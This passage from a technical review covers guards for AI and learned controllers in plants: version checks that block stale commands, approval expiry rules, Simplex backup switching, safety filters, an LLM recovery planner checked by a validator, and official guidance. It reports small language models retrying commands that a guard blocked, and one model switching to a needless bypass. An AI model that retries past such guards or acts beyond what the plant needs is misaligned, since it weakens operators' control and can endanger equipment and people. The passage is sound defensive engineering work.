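For the main test, D'Agati and colleagues simulated a cell controller in software. It held the authoritative record of the line's mode and ran a scan every 10 milliseconds. They submitted a restart command, paused the line at the controller up to 200 milliseconds later, and recorded the line's mode in the scan that executed the command. In another set of trials, they resumed the line shortly after each pause. XAIR checked its replica in every trial, and only how the controller handled the command varied.

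| Controller's treatment of the command | Ran on a paused line | Ran after an undone pause |
|---|---|---|
| Executes it unconditionally | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Interlock | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Version-conditional command | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The first column shows the results of trials with only a pause, and the second shows those with a pause and a resume. The controller still executed every valid command in the control trials.

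A working line wouldn't have a failure rate of 52%, because the researchers deliberately placed the pauses close to the command. The timing of the dangerous interval is a more general finding. On the main test system, at least half of the pauses escaped if they came 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. Over a local wireless network, this happened at 20 to 40 milliseconds. Over a long-distance connection, it began at 160 milliseconds and continued to the longest delay tested, 200 milliseconds. Moving the checking software from the factory to a distant data centre therefore makes this interval later and longer, even if the software runs faster there.

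The zeros are less informative than they look, because a controller that compares two numbers in the same scan that starts the conveyor can't run an outdated command if its program is correct. D'Agati and colleagues describe these results as conformance tests. The tests show that the version number arrived intact and that valid commands still ran.

The researchers repeated the pause test on OpenPLC, software that runs ordinary PLC programs on a general-purpose computer. About one in six unconditional commands acted on a paused line, compared with none of 180 for the interlock and none of 180 for the version check. The conveyor was simulated as a number in memory. Nobody has yet tried the method on a physical PLC with wired inputs and outputs, where a motor also takes time to start and stop.

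### What the version check costs

A version check refuses a command whenever the number has changed, whether or not the change matters. Suppose the database keeps a single number that advances with every update in the cell. If updates arrive at regular intervals at a rate $\lambda$, and the software reads the number twice, $\Delta$ seconds apart, the chance of refusing a valid command is

$$\Pr[\text{refused} \mid \text{valid}] = \min(1,\ \lambda\,\Delta).$$

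At 20 updates a second, XAIR refused 12% of valid commands on the main test system. This implies that

$$\Delta = \frac{0.12}{20\ \text{per second}} = 0.006\ \text{s},$$

or about 6 milliseconds. At 100 updates a second, the formula then predicts $100 \times 0.006 = 60\%$, and the measured figure was 64%. If the updates instead came at random moments, the chance would be $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. The 12% would then imply about 6.4 milliseconds, and the prediction at 100 updates would be only 47%, so the formula for regular updates fits better here.

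A cell with 50 sensors that each report twice a second already produces 100 updates a second. On the small embedded computers, where the two readings were 9 to 10 milliseconds apart, a single version number blocked 95 to 99% of valid commands at that rate. The formula predicts somewhat fewer blocked commands. D'Agati and colleagues suspect that their timing leaves out part of the interval, but they have not isolated the cause.

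A narrower version number avoids most of these refusals. It can advance only when a value the command depends on changes, or only when one of the command's conditions becomes true or false. To compare these choices, the researchers also replayed a recording from a hydraulic test rig, with a command that required the pressure to stay below a limit the recorded pressure never crossed.

| What advances the number | Valid commands refused, 20 unrelated updates a second | 100 unrelated updates a second | Pressure changing below its limit |
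|---|---|---|---|
| Any update | 12% | 64% | 37% |
| A change in a value the command uses | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| A condition becoming true or false | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The number in the bottom row is the most precise, but the database must re-evaluate the registered conditions whenever a value they use changes. With 1,000 conditions, one version of the database handled 53 updates a second when 100 were arriving, and with 10,000 it handled fewer than 5. When the database can't keep up, the replica falls further behind, which lengthens the unprotected interval. Reorganising the data let the database keep up at 1,000 conditions but not at 10,000.

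The same choice arises inside the controller. The researchers added three fast-changing variables to the imitation controller and used one version number to cover everything. At 60 changes a second, XAIR rejected 10% of valid commands before release and the controller rejected 30% of the rest, so 37% never ran. At 300 changes a second, none ran. When the version number covered only the line's mode, the controller rejected none of 800 valid commands at any of the rates.

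Using a number that tracks only a few things matters even more if the number has to stay the same while the planner computes. With 20 updates a second, a number that advances with every update is practically certain to change over one second. If the operator changes the line's mode once an hour on average, a number that tracks only the mode changes in about one second out of 3,600, so the planner would lose about 0.03% of its commands.

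Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in their databases. Across 1,600 harmless changes, checking a version number on each record led to a refusal 80% of the time, while checking the conditions directly never did. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a proposed £80 refund under a £100 limit. Lowering the limit to £90 changes the record but still allows the refund, while lowering it to £50 makes the refund invalid.

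A refusal also has to include information the planner can use. Zheng and colleagues blocked commands when no retry was safe, then recorded whether four small language models tried again. The models retried 48.2% of the time when the notice gave only the version change and they received another reading from a replica, compared with 1.6% when the notice named the failed condition and gave its current value. A clear notice reduces the guard's load but doesn't replace the guard, which would still have to block any retries.

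### How often a plan goes out of date

D'Agati and colleagues used the production log of a job shop, a factory that makes varied products in small batches, to estimate how often the execution gap would matter in practice. They counted a decision as outdated if its machine was idle when the decision was made but had started work before the command was released.

| When the planner decides | Outdated after 1 minute | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
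|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time while the machine is idle | 0.13% | 0.58% | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Same, counting only idle periods of up to 8 hours | 0.97% | 3.9% | 19% | 32% |
| At the moment the machine becomes idle | 14% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant to an automatic planner, because the end of one job is an obvious time to plan the next. But the log can't resolve anything shorter than a minute, so it gives no direct estimate for a planner that answers in a second. It also records changes in production, so an operator who reaches in to clear a jam may leave no entry.

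The researchers then replayed a month of the log through the checking software, with plant time running 4,320 times faster than normal. Each test used about 2,000 decisions. With a delay of 30 plant minutes, 35 decisions were out of date at release, and with a delay of 240 minutes, 147 were. Direct release let all of them through, while XAIR blocked them all, whichever type of version number it used. XAIR also blocked about 2% of valid decisions when it used the number that advanced with every update, but none when it used the narrower ones.

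The rate found in one factory's log can't be applied to other factories. D'Agati and colleagues recommend the method mainly for commands that can do serious harm or that wait a long time, which seems right. A simple interlock may be enough for a command that is sent within a second and can at worst waste a part.

### Stops must not wait

These checks apply to commands that start or increase activity. XAIR authorises any properly formed stop without checking its age or conditions, and no other command can block it. If stops had to pass the same checks, XAIR would reject them whenever a condition had become false or the database was down, which is often when someone most needs to stop the line. The operator's policy determines which commands count as stops, so a planner can't label a restart as a stop to avoid the checks.

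The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets similar priorities. Stop controls take precedence over start controls, and a network failure must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. XAIR handles only routine stops from supervisory software, while emergency stops take a separate path through safety-rated equipment.

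A stop also has to cancel restarts that are already on their way. XAIR records the time of each stop and refuses any other command for the same equipment that the planner decided on before then. The comparison uses the time of the decision, so it also covers the planner's computing time. In 330 trials, the researchers held a restart at its last check for 40 milliseconds and sent a stop within 60 milliseconds of submitting the restart. XAIR released 238 of the restarts after the stop without the cancellation rule, and none with it. The rule cannot block a restart that has already left the gateway, which only the controller can still refuse.

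### Conditions that nobody declared

XAIR checks only the conditions listed in the contract and can't detect missing ones. When the researchers left out the requirement that the line be in run mode, XAIR released the restart after every pause. Their remedy is a list of mandatory conditions for each type of command, which the operator sets and planners can't remove. With the run-mode requirement on that list, XAIR blocked all the outdated restarts. But the operator has to foresee which conditions will be needed, and setting such limits in advance had already proved difficult with BCOOLER.

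Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their contracts did not cover. In one, another job began to use a file after the model had decided to delete it. The condition check let all five unsafe actions through. The cruder version check caught three, because those hazards happened to change the record that the action depended on. A version number that covers more data therefore gives some protection against forgotten conditions, but it also causes more refusals, which a plant might reasonably accept for a rare and dangerous command.

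Even a complete set of conditions would not make the action physically safe. The contract can require the gripper to be open, but it can't limit the arm's force or keep a hand out of its path. D'Agati and colleagues leave those tasks to the safety-rated controllers. Their prototype also doesn't verify who is sending a command or updating the database, so a plant would have to add those checks before using it.

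### Approvals with an expiry time

When the relevant state is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, its distance from the limit gives some idea of how long an approval will stay valid. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, use this in systems where a language model approves or rejects each action before software carries it out. They estimate the lifetime of an approval as

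$$\delta_t = \min\left(\delta_{\max},\ \frac{\max(m_t, 0)}{\max(v_t, \varepsilon)}\right), \qquad v_t = 0.1\,|z_t - z_{t-1}| + 0.9\,v_{t-1}.$$

$z_t$ is the measured quantity, $m_t$ is its distance from the limit on the safe side, and $v_t$ is a running average of its recent changes. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the quantity is steady, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the result. The formula resembles the rule that divides the distance to a limit by the machine's fastest possible rate of change, but it uses the average recent change instead.

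Suppose a wireless network must keep its packet loss at or below 10%. The loss is 6% and has recently changed by an average of 0.4 percentage points per step, so the approval lasts for $4/0.4 = 10$ steps. If 2 seconds pass between measurement and action and each step lasts a quarter of a second, the approval is 8 steps old when the action starts, so the software proceeds. At a loss of 8%, the approval would last only 5 steps, so the software would use a fallback action.

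Shraga and colleagues tested the rule on five simulated computing systems. A fixed program judged whether each action was acceptable at first and whether it would still be acceptable in the state recorded eight steps later. Of the initially correct approvals that each method let through, the table gives the percentage that had become wrong by then.

| Simulated system | Without expiry | With expiry |
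|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud resource simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition under changing load | 6.8% | 0% |
| Dispatch of computing jobs | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A rule that rejected nearly everything would also score close to zero, so these percentages don't show that the rule is useful. Shraga and colleagues compared overall performance for only one of the five systems, the sensor network, using a reward where higher is better. The expiry rule matched the score without expiry, −960. A fixed age limit on every approval scored −1,200, and a rule based only on the distance from the limit scored −1,050.

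Because of that difference, the estimate is not a guarantee. In the example, packet loss jumps 5 percentage points in a single step, from 6% to 11%, although the approval had ten steps left. The jump raises the running average to $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.86$, which shortens later approvals but comes too late for this one. The rule also tracks only one quantity, and an action can become unsafe for reasons that quantity doesn't reflect.

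The test takes its later states from recordings in which the action was not delayed, so it doesn't show how the system would have behaved during the delay. The approvals in the table also came from the fixed program, not a language model. In a separate test on the sensor network, 11.5 to 36.8% of the actions that four language models approved were unacceptable eight steps later, but some of those had been wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues have not yet applied the expiry rule to a language model's approvals.

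None of the five systems controls industrial machinery. The rule might suit a slow tank or reactor better than a wireless network, because a tank's level or a reactor's temperature can't change suddenly. But an expiry time can't predict an operator's pause, because the line's mode has no distance to a limit and changes without warning. A plant would need the version check for pauses.

An expired approval needs a safe fallback, just as a timeout on a frozen reading does. Refusing to restart a conveyor leaves it stopped, which is usually safe, but refusing to correct a reactor's cooling may leave the reactor in danger.

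## Backup controllers and safety filters: a microgrid

A version check or an expiry rule can block a bad command, but something must still determine what the machine does next. A conveyor can usually stay still, whereas a power grid or a hot reactor needs continuous control, so another controller has to take over. The Simplex architecture provides a simpler backup controller and a switch that transfers control to it while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

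Lui Sha set out the idea behind Simplex in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

### Two controllers and a switch

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts of the architecture: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that selects which of them acts. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade software while a system was running.

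Like an untested upgrade, a neural network fits the high-performance role because it may work better, but nobody can prove that it always will. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for learned systems because realistic ones still cannot be completely verified.

Software that sorts a list can use the same idea by running a fast, unproven routine, checking the result, and running a slow, proven routine if the result is wrong. A machine's monitor can't wait for the result, because by then a bad command may have pushed the machine too far. It has to switch controllers earlier, and deciding when is the hard part of the design.

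### Marking the safe region

A microgrid is a small power network with its own sources, such as solar panels and a diesel generator. It can run connected to the main grid or in isolation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies Simplex to the inverter that converts the panels' direct current to alternating current. The high-performance controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The backup is a droop controller, a standard rule that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

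One component of the alternating output voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 V, or between 465.6 and 494.4 V. The grid was a model running on RTDS, a real-time simulator that the power industry uses.

Voltage alone can't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe operation. A steady 494 V is acceptable, but a voltage that is rising quickly through 494 V will cross the limit before the backup can turn it around. Damare and colleagues therefore used a barrier function $h(x)$, a single number that depends on the grid's whole electrical state $x$. Where $h$ is positive, the backup can keep the voltage within its limits. In unsafe states $h$ is negative. With the backup in control, $h$ must satisfy

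$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \sigma(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ does. This allows $h$ to fall while it is large, but only slowly near zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. The backup therefore never carries the grid out of the safe region.

An optimisation program found $h$ by starting with a small region in which the backup could provably keep the microgrid, then enlarging it step by step. The resulting formulas had 41 to 92 terms, depending on which power sources were connected.

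### Deriving the switching condition

The switch makes a decision every 3.2 milliseconds. It has to estimate what $h$ will be one step later if it accepts the neural network's command $u$. The estimate is a Taylor series, which adds to the present value its rate of change, then the change in that rate, and so on:

$$\hat{h}(x,u) = h + \dot{h}\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ddot{h}\,\eta^2 + \dots,$$

where $\eta$ is the time step and the dots over $h$ mark rates of change under the command $u$. Cutting the series short leaves an error. Let $\lambda(u)$ be the largest that error can be within the grid's operating range. The switch gives control to the backup if

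$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0,$$

or if the grid is so close to the edge of its operating range that it could leave the range within one step. The second condition is necessary because $\lambda$ is valid only inside the range.

Suppose for simplicity that $h = 494.4 - v$, the distance to the upper voltage limit. If a command would raise the voltage by an estimated 0.6 V and the estimate may be off by 0.2 V, the switch acts at 493.6 V.

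The neural network regains control when the grid is well inside its operating range and $h \ge m\,\eta\,|\dot{h}|$. At its present rate of change, the margin $h$ would then take at least $m$ steps to reach zero. If $h$ is 2.4 V and is changing by 0.8 V per step, the network can just return with $m = 3$ but not with $m = 4$. A larger $m$ prevents rapid switching but leaves the slower backup in control for longer.

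### Results on the simulated grid

Damare and colleagues compared the two controllers from 100 random starting states for each of three grid arrangements. They then ran an attack program that started from 100,000 states and searched for states in which the neural network would choose a command that the backup couldn't recover from.

| Power sources | Backup's settling time | Neural network's settling time | Dangerous states found |
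|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, with the main grid | 102.3 ms | 67.5 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, isolated | 108.8 ms | 76.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, isolated | 115.7 ms | 81.1 ms | 5 |

The switch never intervened in the ordinary runs. Each of the dangerous states led to a voltage violation when the neural network ran alone, but none did with the switch in place. Such states are rare, but a controller with this time step makes about 27 million decisions a day, so it may still encounter them.

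The periods when the backup was in control also provided training data for the neural network. After retraining, the network no longer caused violations from any of the dangerous states when $m$ was 3 or 4. When $m$ was 2, the backup was in control for less time, and some of the states remained dangerous.

To check that the switch didn't act too early, the researchers replaced the neural network with a crude controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch acted at 492.1 V on average, 2.8 steps (about 9 milliseconds) before the limit. This margin is tight and depends on up-to-date measurements.

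The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and the round trip delayed each command by one step. The switch ran inside the simulator, so it could compare each delayed command with the grid's current state. If the switch had also used data one step old, it would have lost more than a third of its margin.

The safety proof covers a noise-free mathematical model of the grid. The model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21% in the comparison runs, but a physical grid could differ from the model by more. Damare and colleagues list noise and other uncertainty as future work.

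### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the learned controller entirely. A safety filter instead changes its command only as much as safety requires, and passes a safe command through unaltered. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe a filter from the engineering company Bosch. In its simplest form, it solves

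$$\min_u\ |u - u_{\text{des}}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-s)\,h(x_k),$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the learned controller proposes and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The inequality lets the safety margin shrink by at most a fraction $s$ per step.

The tank from the earlier examples has its rim 20 cm above the set point. If the level is $e$ centimetres above the set point, the margin is $h = 20 - e$. A command $u$ raises the level by $u$ centimetres over the next minute, so the inequality becomes

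$$20 - (e + u) \ge (1-s)(20 - e), \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le s\,(20 - e).$$

At a level of 10 cm with $s = 0.5$, the filter passes a command to raise the level by 4 cm but reduces an 8 cm command to 5 cm. The next table shows the level in centimetres when a faulty policy commands an 8 cm rise every minute.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
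| $s = 1$ | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $s = 0.5$ | 0 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| $s = 0.2$ | 0 | 4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 13.4 |

With $s = 1$, the filter does nothing until the last moment and then stops the water exactly at the rim, which leaves no room for measurement error. A small $s$ keeps the water further from the rim but also interferes with harmless commands.

### Tests on a motor and a wheeled loader

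Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on an electric motor running at 1,000 revolutions per minute, where it limited the currents. To save time, they solved the optimisation in advance and stored the answer as 127 simple formulas, each for its own region. Choosing and evaluating the right formula took at most 28 microseconds of the controller's 150-microsecond cycle. A smaller $s$ produced earlier and smoother corrections, as intended.

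The test used a step change in voltage as the unsafe command rather than the output of a learned controller, and it ran the filter on a prototyping computer rather than a PLC. The test is good evidence that a filter can be fast enough for industrial drives. The method also requires a linear model, which suits a motor at constant speed better than a chemical reactor.

Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, did use learned controllers, on a 23.2-ton machine that moves soil and gravel. One chose the target speed and steering angle four times a second. The other adjusted the engine and brakes 100 times a second to reach the target speed. The filter between them corrected the targets.

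This filter predicts the loader's path over the next 15 steps, or 3.75 seconds, and requires that at the end of that path the loader could still stop before reaching any obstacle. If the filter finds no solution at some step, the loader follows the rest of the last safe plan and then stops. The prediction model is much simpler than the real machine, so Roullier and colleagues compared its predictions with recorded drives and added the largest position error they found as a safety margin around every obstacle.

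In simulation, a filter that corrected only the next command made the loader's speed jump back and forth in front of the first obstacle, and the loader never got past it. A filter that corrected the whole plan passed every obstacle but strayed from the route. The researchers' own version, which also penalised distance from the intended path, completed the course in 137 seconds instead of 177.

On the real loader, the researchers placed the route within 0.75 m of a corridor wall, which is less than half the machine's width. The filter steered the loader away, and its side stayed about half a metre from the walls. The test covered only one production cycle in known surroundings, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle an obstacle missing from the map.

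### When the backup reads the same sensor

All of these designs assume that the safety logic has correct information about the machine's state. On the microgrid, the neural network and the backup had the same two inputs, both current measurements. On the loader, the learned policy and the filter both relied on GPS position data.

If a filter and the controller it is supposed to correct use the same false reading, both can fail. If the tank's true level is 17 cm but the gauge shows 12 cm, a filter with $s = 1$ allows a command to raise the level by 8 cm, and the tank overflows. Simplex would fail in the same way, and a monitor at Texas City that used only the flooded transmitter would have been wrong too.

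The attack on the microgrid does not test this weakness, because the runs began in the dangerous states and the switch apparently received true measurements of them. The loader's safety margin would also miss a constant GPS offset, because the offset would be in both the predictions and the positions used to check them.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate computing remains vulnerable to correlated faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared failures. The switch needs an independent sensor most, since the backup can't help if the switch never activates it. The methods for finding bad sensors can also trigger the switch, for instance when the measured level doesn't match the flows. But the backup then needs an action that doesn't depend on the suspect reading, such as closing the tank's inlet.

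### How old data shrinks the safe region

The safety logic also has to allow for the age of its data. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026), a study of drones that take turns broadcasting their positions, argues that the error from old data is at most the drones' relative speed multiplied by the age of the data. Its filter keeps drones 40 cm farther apart than the collision distance, so at a relative speed of 2 metres per second it can tolerate data up to 0.2 seconds old. The paper presents this as a scaling argument, not a guarantee.

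The same rule applies to the tank. If the level can rise by at most $r$ centimetres a minute and the reading is $a$ minutes old, the filter should assume the worst and require

$$u \le s\,(20 - e_{\text{read}} - r\,a).$$

Suppose that $r = 8$, $s = 1$ and the last reading was 4 cm.

| Age of reading | Highest possible level now | Largest rise the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 4 cm | 16 cm |
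| 1 minute | 12 cm | 8 cm |
| 2 minutes | 20 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 minutes | 28 cm | None: it must drain 8 cm |

After three minutes the tank may have overflowed or may still be at 4 cm, and the filter must drain it in either case.

The time between checks has a similar effect. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) shows that a machine can be safe at one check and beyond recovery at the next, even with a perfect filter. Its remedy is to move the activation boundary farther from the danger by the distance the machine can travel between checks. Damare and colleagues shrink the microgrid's operating range by one step of movement for the same reason. A complete margin is the machine's fastest speed multiplied by the sum of the reading's age, the interval between checks and the time the backup needs to take effect, plus an allowance for sensor error.

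For the loader, Roullier and colleagues allowed for one 0.25-second period. At 2 m/s, their formula gives a stopping distance of 2.8 m plus 0.5 m for that period. If the position were one second old, the machine would need another 2 m. The filter once took 0.59 seconds to send a new command, more than twice the allowance, although the loader was moving slowly at the time.

A filter that keeps a record of past commands can be less conservative if the valve has carried them out. If the last two commands each raised the tank level by 1 cm, a two-minute-old reading of 4 cm implies a current level of about 6 cm. If that prediction could be off by 2 cm, the filter can allow a rise of 12 cm instead of none.

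*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out that a safety filter cannot change commands already on their way to the machine, so its guarantee can begin only if the machine stays safe while those commands take effect. Large prediction errors weaken the guarantee further, because the filter then keeps the machine only within a larger region around the safe one, and this region grows with the error. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) similarly concludes that filters that estimate a network's state from local data don't guarantee safety in general. One remedy is to give them a tighter safe region than the real one.

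### Machines that can't simply stop

Stopping is a convenient backup because a stationary loader stays safe without further decisions. However, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes that a filter with a braking backup must look further ahead than the machine's stopping time.

An isolated microgrid has no safe stopped state. If its inverter shuts down, customers may lose power, so Damare and colleagues chose a backup that keeps regulating the voltage. An exothermic reactor is similar, because it can keep heating up after its feed stops and may need cooling for hours. Its backup needs working valves, power and usually measurements, so the plant should also plan for losing those measurements, for example with a fixed valve position or a timed shutdown sequence.

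Even a simple limit can be harmful if the machine depends on continuous control. Grid inverters must cap their current to protect their semiconductors. Joswig-Jones and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Control of Grid-Interfacing Inverters with Current Magnitude Limits*, warn that many common current limiters change the inverter's behaviour unpredictably and can make it unstable. They propose a safety filter that keeps the current within the cap while changing the intended voltage control as little as possible. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that, for one design and under its assumptions, the filter intervenes only a finite number of times and then stays off.

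### The cost of switching too early

Every margin for delay or error makes the filter intervene needlessly more often. When readings are two minutes old, the tank's filter blocks any rise once the reading reaches 4 cm. If the level normally swings by 6 cm, the filter will disrupt ordinary operation, and someone will be tempted to loosen it. A faster sensor is a better remedy because it widens the permitted range without adding risk.

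How much disruption a false alarm causes depends on the backup. On the microgrid, an unnecessary switch delays voltage settling by about 35 milliseconds. On the loader, an unnecessary stop interrupts production. A plant whose backup causes little disruption can therefore use a cautious switch, while a more disruptive backup justifies spending more on better data and a more accurate model.

Having more than one backup also helps. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that a Simplex system can permit only states from which its backup can provably recover. Their system chooses among several backups as conditions change. In the tank, opening the outlet might guarantee recovery from levels up to 12 cm, and opening the outlet while closing the inlet might guarantee it up to 16 cm.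 With both backups available, the learned controller can use the range up to 16 cm. Jäger and colleagues tested their method on a path-following robot, including the physical machine. The robot remained safe under injected faults and with a controller trained by imitation.

### A language model that proposes recoveries

Droop control and stopping are fixed responses, but some faults need a plan, such as rerouting liquid around a broken pump. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) have a language model do the planning but don't let it operate anything.

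When a monitor detects a fault, software retrieves the relevant facts about the plant, such as which valves serve which tank. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. Ordinary controllers run the valves and pumps throughout.

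The validator can be a set of rules or a simulation. Rules are fast and catch references to a valve that doesn't exist or steps that the procedure forbids, but they miss physical problems. For example, the rules may permit a target reactor temperature of 70 °C that can't be reached because a cooling valve is stuck. A simulation can detect that, but it takes longer, so the model gets fewer attempts.

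The tutorial reports no performance figures. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated reactor, running each model ten times per fault.

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: blocked line | 10 | 10 |
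| Mixing: sensor fault | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The table counts successful recoveries. In the reactor tests, a run that ended with the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant kept running, so these failures should not be read as accidents. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections, while GPT-4o-mini never recovered after a first rejection. In the mixing plant's sensor-fault runs, GPT-4o-mini often switched to a bypass although the normal route still worked, which amounts to a needless intervention by the planner.

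These experiments made validation easier than it would be in a plant, because the monitoring software supplied the type of fault and the simulation that checked each plan represented the plant accurately. A wrong diagnosis would make the validator test the plan against the wrong fault, and a sensor error would start the simulation from a false state. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can't test faults nobody has modelled, and that noise or a mismatch with the real plant would require wider safety margins. Newer language models would probably propose better plans, but they wouldn't correct the validator's errors.

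The validator also differs from a Simplex switch in that it checks whether the plan reaches a good state, while the switch checks whether the backup could still recover after the next command. A plan that works only if every step succeeds can therefore pass the validator but leave the fallback unable to recover if a valve sticks halfway through. Checking at each step that the fallback could still take over would close that gap.

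Time is the other limit. The two models averaged 33 and 41 seconds per run on the mixing plant, and 52 and 43 on the reactor. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model controlled two small laboratory heaters while a fan blew on one of them. The heaters stayed on while the model was working, so the temperatures changed before it finished. This led to more rejected proposals, and the average decision took 34 seconds, compared with 12 in a simulation that paused for the model. The average temperature error on the real heaters was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller.

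The reactor from the earlier example can reach its temperature limit in 30 seconds, before a planner this slow would finish. In a plant like that, the fallback has to act first, for example by cutting the feed and opening the cooling valve. The language model can then work out how to return to production.

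## Official guidance, safety standards and law

A plant owner who adds a backup controller or a safety filter still has to decide how reliable it must be and who should check it. Safety standards give numerical targets for conventional protection systems, and from 20 January 2027 EU law will require an outside assessment of some machine-learning safety systems. Official guidance on AI in plants is more general. Neither the agencies' 2025 guidance nor the EU regulation sets a maximum age for a sensor reading, so owners and manufacturers must set their own limit.

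### Four principles for plant owners

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

As part of the first principle, the agencies want staff to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses, because operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. Under the second, owners should ask whether an established technology already does the job. They should also negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain where a product contains AI, report signs that it can act inappropriately, and let the operator switch it off. These terms matter more now that some control systems include AI control as a standard function.

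The agencies warn that the quality of the training data limits how well a model performs, and that examples of rare, safety-related situations are hard to collect. They recommend using operators' knowledge to find such examples. To address model drift, they recommend setting safe operating bounds, watching for departures from them and validating the model regularly.

Testing should start on purpose-built equipment, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real controllers connected to a simulated plant. The AI should run in production only after these stages, for further testing. Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional control, and update their existing safety procedures to cover AI failures and ways to bypass the AI.

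The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval is practical for a maintenance forecast or a slow set point change, but a person cannot approve thousands of corrections a second. The Yokkaichi controller has moved its valves without prior approval since 2022. For active systems, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to bring a person in when needed, which is more realistic than having someone approve every action.

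Such alerts help only if operators believe them, so the agencies ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a detector checks a plant once an hour, real faults occur four times a year, and 1% of checks on a healthy plant raise a false alarm. Operators then get about 88 false alarms a year and at most 4 real ones.

The agencies want to keep language models out of safety decisions. They also note that these models usually have randomness built in deliberately, so the same input can produce different answers. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass it again.

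### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies recognise that AI may be too slow for some control tasks and that cloud connections add delay. They ask owners to test for latency and log timestamps, inputs and outputs. But they give no maximum age for a reading, no method for marking an old value and no rule for what a controller should do when a value is missing.

The worked example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has the same gap. It limits data traffic to 80% of network bandwidth but sets no limit on the age of a reading. This hardly matters for a 30-day forecast, but outdated readings could cause a reactor controller to fail.

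A single time limit would be wrong for most machines, because how long an input stays usable depends on how quickly the machine can reach a dangerous state. The agencies could still have asked every owner to record a time limit for each input, the basis for it, and the action to take when it expires.

They also recommend continuously refining models with new plant data. This can correct drift, but the refined model is no longer the one that passed the tests. For this reason, a technical report on AI and functional safety from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces that report unchanged. Engineers can reconcile the two positions by retraining a copy, repeating the tests and installing the new version only if it passes.

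### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly and on time, such as a valve closing when a tank is too full. The general international standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both grade each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

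| Level | Average chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
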